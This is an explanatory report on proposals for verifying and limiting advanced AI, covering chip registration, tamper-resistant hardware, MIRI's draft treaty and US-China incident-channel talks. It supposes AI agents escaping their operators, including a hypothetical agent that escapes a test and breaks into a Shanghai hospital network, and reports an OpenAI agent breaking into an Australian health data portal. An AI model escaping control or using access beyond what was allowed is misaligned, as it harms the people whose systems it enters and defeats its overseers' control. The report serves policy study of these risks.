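The Geneva talks deal with weapons, but some researchers also want governments to limit the development of advanced AI, mainly because they fear that a race would end in loss of control. Their proposals range from marking military software to banning large training runs. No government has accepted such limits. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious accidents.

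### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

A ban on a model that helps an air force plan strikes would also hurt civilian users, since the same model may help a railway plan its timetable. The ban would be hard to verify because a model is a set of files, and a government that deletes one copy in front of witnesses may have kept another. To find out what a model can do, inspectors might need to see its weights, its training data and the tasks that the armed forces give it, and they could take that information back to their own countries.

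Limits on advanced AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads with a detector, which didn't disrupt the missile base much. They point out that no comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

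In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how well a technology suits arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | What would close inspection reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and combat aircraft | Usually, from a distance | Governments need little close inspection |
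| Nuclear technology | Often only by inspecting sites | Mostly the nuclear industry |
| AI | Rarely | Much of the economy and the armed forces |

Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where governments can't check an agreement without exposing secrets they value more than the agreement. They therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of a leading AI model might learn about both, as well as the company's commercial secrets.

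The difficulty of separating military AI projects from civilian ones is the strongest argument against agreements on how countries may use AI, but it matters less for limits on the size of training runs. Such a limit would apply to every large model, whatever its purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to make that distinction. However, countries would also give up the civilian benefits of larger models.

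### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would leave AI itself unrestricted and make military uses of it easier to recognise. They take encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither government did it to help arms control.

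AI is making military versions of other technologies harder to distinguish from civilian ones. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could put missiles on an automated cargo ship that looked like any other. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to counter this. Military AI would carry a cryptographic mark, run on distinctive hardware or isolated networks, and show its reasoning in a form people could check. Members would audit each other's systems and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards.

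The cartel's proponents expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a great deal of AI and could likewise refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

The cartel could work only if cheating brought a small advantage that the cheater could not hide for long. Vaynman and Volpe accept that no country would join if the first to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals. They assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, so their proposal fits a world in which AI spreads quickly, not the one Leopold Aschenbrenner describes.

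A mark also identifies a system only if the government that runs it chooses to apply the mark. A state that wanted to hide a system would leave it unmarked, and the other members would have to search civilian networks to find it. The cartel would do little about loss of control, because an unmarked commercial model could escape its operators' control as easily as a military one.

### What governments can count

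Training a leading model requires a very large number of specialised chips, and chips are easier to count than software. Few factories can make the best ones. An international body could register the factories, record each chip as it leaves, and list the data centres where the chips end up.

As a second check, governments could monitor power use, which would probably reveal a huge training site but not a small one. A current AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see its buildings, cooling plant and power lines. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

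A state could evade the count by hiding chips before registration began, making some in secret, or reporting chips as broken and moving them elsewhere. It could also spread them across many ordinary-looking sites or rent computing power abroad. The US government is already concerned about renting, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations use, according to The Straits Times.

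In *Part III* of a study of hardware for governing AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think an agreement could tolerate this because the most powerful models, which they consider the main danger to international security, need far more. This argument would be weaker if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

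Counting chips also gets harder if more countries make advanced ones. China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy while it builds up its own industry. An agreement would have to cover Chinese factories as well as those that supply American companies.

### What a chip could prove about its own work

A complete list of chips would not show how they were being used. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant enclosure, a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The second processor would check the chip's work and produce claims that others could verify. For example, it might confirm that the chip had not been used in any training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data.

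Such hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In one, chips would report the computations they had run, and governments would decide how to respond to violations. In the other, chips would block forbidden computations. Governments could update the rules, but they would first have to agree on who must approve a change.

Each side would fear that the other had hidden a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They also doubt that existing commercial security chips are good enough, because manufacturers rush new products to market and cut testing short. Rival countries could examine an existing design together or develop a new one. If they did not trust each other enough to do that, each bloc could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors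 gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 to 10 per cent.

Someone could also sabotage the chips in the factory. As one of several precautions, inspectors would take a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand, and test it thoroughly. If a fraction p of all devices is tested and n of them are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, this gives:

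| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

These figures assume that the tests never miss a flaw. Even so, they show that sampling would probably catch a government trying to train a large model in secret, because it would need to compromise thousands of devices. Sampling is less useful against theft, since a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a finished model out of the system.

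Chips already in use lack this hardware, so an early agreement would have to rely more on registration and visits. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the whole system could grow fairly quickly, while a very high level of assurance would take longer.

### What still needs people

Someone has to confirm that the listed chips are in the building, that their seals are unbroken and that there are no unlisted machines in the next room. Aarne and Petrie propose placing cameras and a representative of each major bloc in the factories, and checking workers for links to intelligence agencies. They would also send chips to testing laboratories and customers at random, so that an attacker who compromised a batch couldn't arrange to receive it.

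A government could delay an inspection, clean up the site beforehand, or bribe or threaten an inspector. It might also refuse access by claiming that the inspectors were spies, which would sometimes be true. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search independently for hidden factories and data centres, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes.

Verification methods work best together. A state that diverted 10,000 chips would have to falsify the register, explain the missing machines to inspectors, hide the electricity use of the new site and keep hundreds of engineers quiet. It might manage any one of these, but each adds to the risk of exposure.

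### Guaranteeing the balance of power or sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees from sovereignty guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee limits how far one state can get ahead of others. The United States and China might, for example, agree on the share of the world's AI computing power each could use. A sovereignty guarantee lets one state get ahead but protects the others' independence. Chips might, for instance, block operations against another country's elections or power grid.

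Both would be difficult to negotiate. The Institute for Progress estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so the United States would lose a great deal by accepting equal shares, and China would gain little from an agreement that preserved the present ratio. A sovereignty guarantee avoids that dispute but is technically more demanding. The same skill at finding flaws in a power company's software can be used to repair it or attack it, and a chip would have to detect which was happening.

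Hardware of this kind might still help with the commitment problem that James Fearon described, because a limit built into a rising state's chips would be harder to break than a promise. But the state could later make new chips without the limit, so the guarantee would last only as long as other governments could monitor its chip factories.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published one of the most detailed treaty proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop development of more capable general AI until it can continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

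The draft sets its main limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed under monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft would ban new training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. According to common estimates, OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which finished training before 2023, so the limit on new runs is about a twentieth of that amount.

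To enforce the limits, governments would track chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This low threshold makes it harder to pass the upper limit by combining unmonitored clusters. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the monitored range and five years to pass the upper limit. A single unmonitored cluster is therefore not very dangerous, but 60 working together, with about a thousand chips in total, could pass the limit in a month.

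Limits on chips would also become less effective as AI methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run within the legal limit would achieve as much after five years as one 32 times larger does today. For this reason, the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would find that ban much harder to check than a list of chips, because researchers can develop ideas without special equipment. They would depend on interviews, intelligence and people willing to report their employers.

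If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition could deny it chips and impose other penalties. As a last resort, its members could sabotage or attack a project they believed was close to superintelligence.

The treaty's provision for attacks on data centres could itself cause a war. An attack on a small country with one data centre might resemble Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor, but an attack on China, Russia or the United States would be a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state. The treaty might also break down in the way most likely to lead to such an attack, if one leading power left and the other feared that its rival was about to build superintelligence.

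Supporters can answer that governments may attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty, as Dan Hendrycks and others predict. A treaty would at least make the limit clear to everyone and give a suspected country a way to prove its innocence. It would also set the limit at the concentration of computing power, as David Abecassis of MIRI recommends, so governments could act early and with less drastic measures. Whether these advantages justify the risk of war depends mainly on how likely one thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence is. Someone who considers it nearly certain will accept a dangerous treaty to prevent it, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' much lower estimate of the danger will worry more about enforcement.

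China might also object that a freeze would leave American companies with the best models. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A few politicians support the aim. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in late November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

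### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The governments' own talks have been much more modest. When Xi Jinping and President Biden met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they authorised talks on AI that could lead to an emergency channel. At the resulting meeting in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side mostly wanted to discuss export controls. The talks later lapsed until the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026.

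Economic officials did much to revive US-Chinese talks on AI. Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at a bank's offices in New York. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of wider consultations on trade.

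After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government was more tentative, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should jointly prevent its misuse.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, and would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them. The Commerce Department tightened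 the chip rules six days after the speech.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent reported an unwritten understanding on military decisions.

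That day Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The White House had promised that the dialogue would hold its own session in November, but reports of the summit mention only the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether the session took place. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

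### How an incident channel might work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia and suspect American intelligence. A working channel might handle it like this:

1. The company reports the escape to an American agency, as the law requires.
2. The agency's technical staff decide that it is serious enough to tell China.
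3. They send their Chinese counterparts a warning, with information that helps them to block the agent.
4. The Chinese staff check the information, stop the intrusion and tell their leaders that it was probably an accident.

Much of what a U.S.-China AI alert channel would need does not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and find technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

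Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. This has already happened between friendly countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm. If the threshold is too low, the staff will spend their time on trivial intrusions, but if it is too high, they may send no warning until the other side has begun to retaliate.

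Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel is easier to use for accidents, but a government that had ordered an attack could use it to claim that an agent had escaped. A warning would be more believable if it helped the victim stop the damage. That help might require the sender to reveal how its systems work, but Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

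### Confidence-building rather than arms control

War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. They don't restrict what either country may develop or change which country is ahead, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. An arms control agreement would set a limit, such as the one in MIRI's draft, and give each side a way to check whether the other was complying.

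Such measures helped Washington and Moscow reduce the risk of conflict during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1972 agreement reduced the danger of incidents at sea, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk. They extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

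A country can also abandon these measures easily. In 2023, when it was already fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Even so, a government that suddenly stops sharing information can give its neighbours a useful warning. Diplomats may also come to value the talks for their own sake and neglect the practical benefits.

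The need for better communication is already real. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, AI produced a false piece of intelligence that almost led to war between Washington and Beijing. An incident channel designed for escaped agents might not have helped in that case, unless its staff could also use it to check a doubtful report.

The former official Chris McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to accept limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for now is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

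Some of that domestic work would also help with a later treaty. A government that requires its companies to report serious incidents will know more about what they are building, and it would need that knowledge to assure another country that none of them was exceeding a limit.
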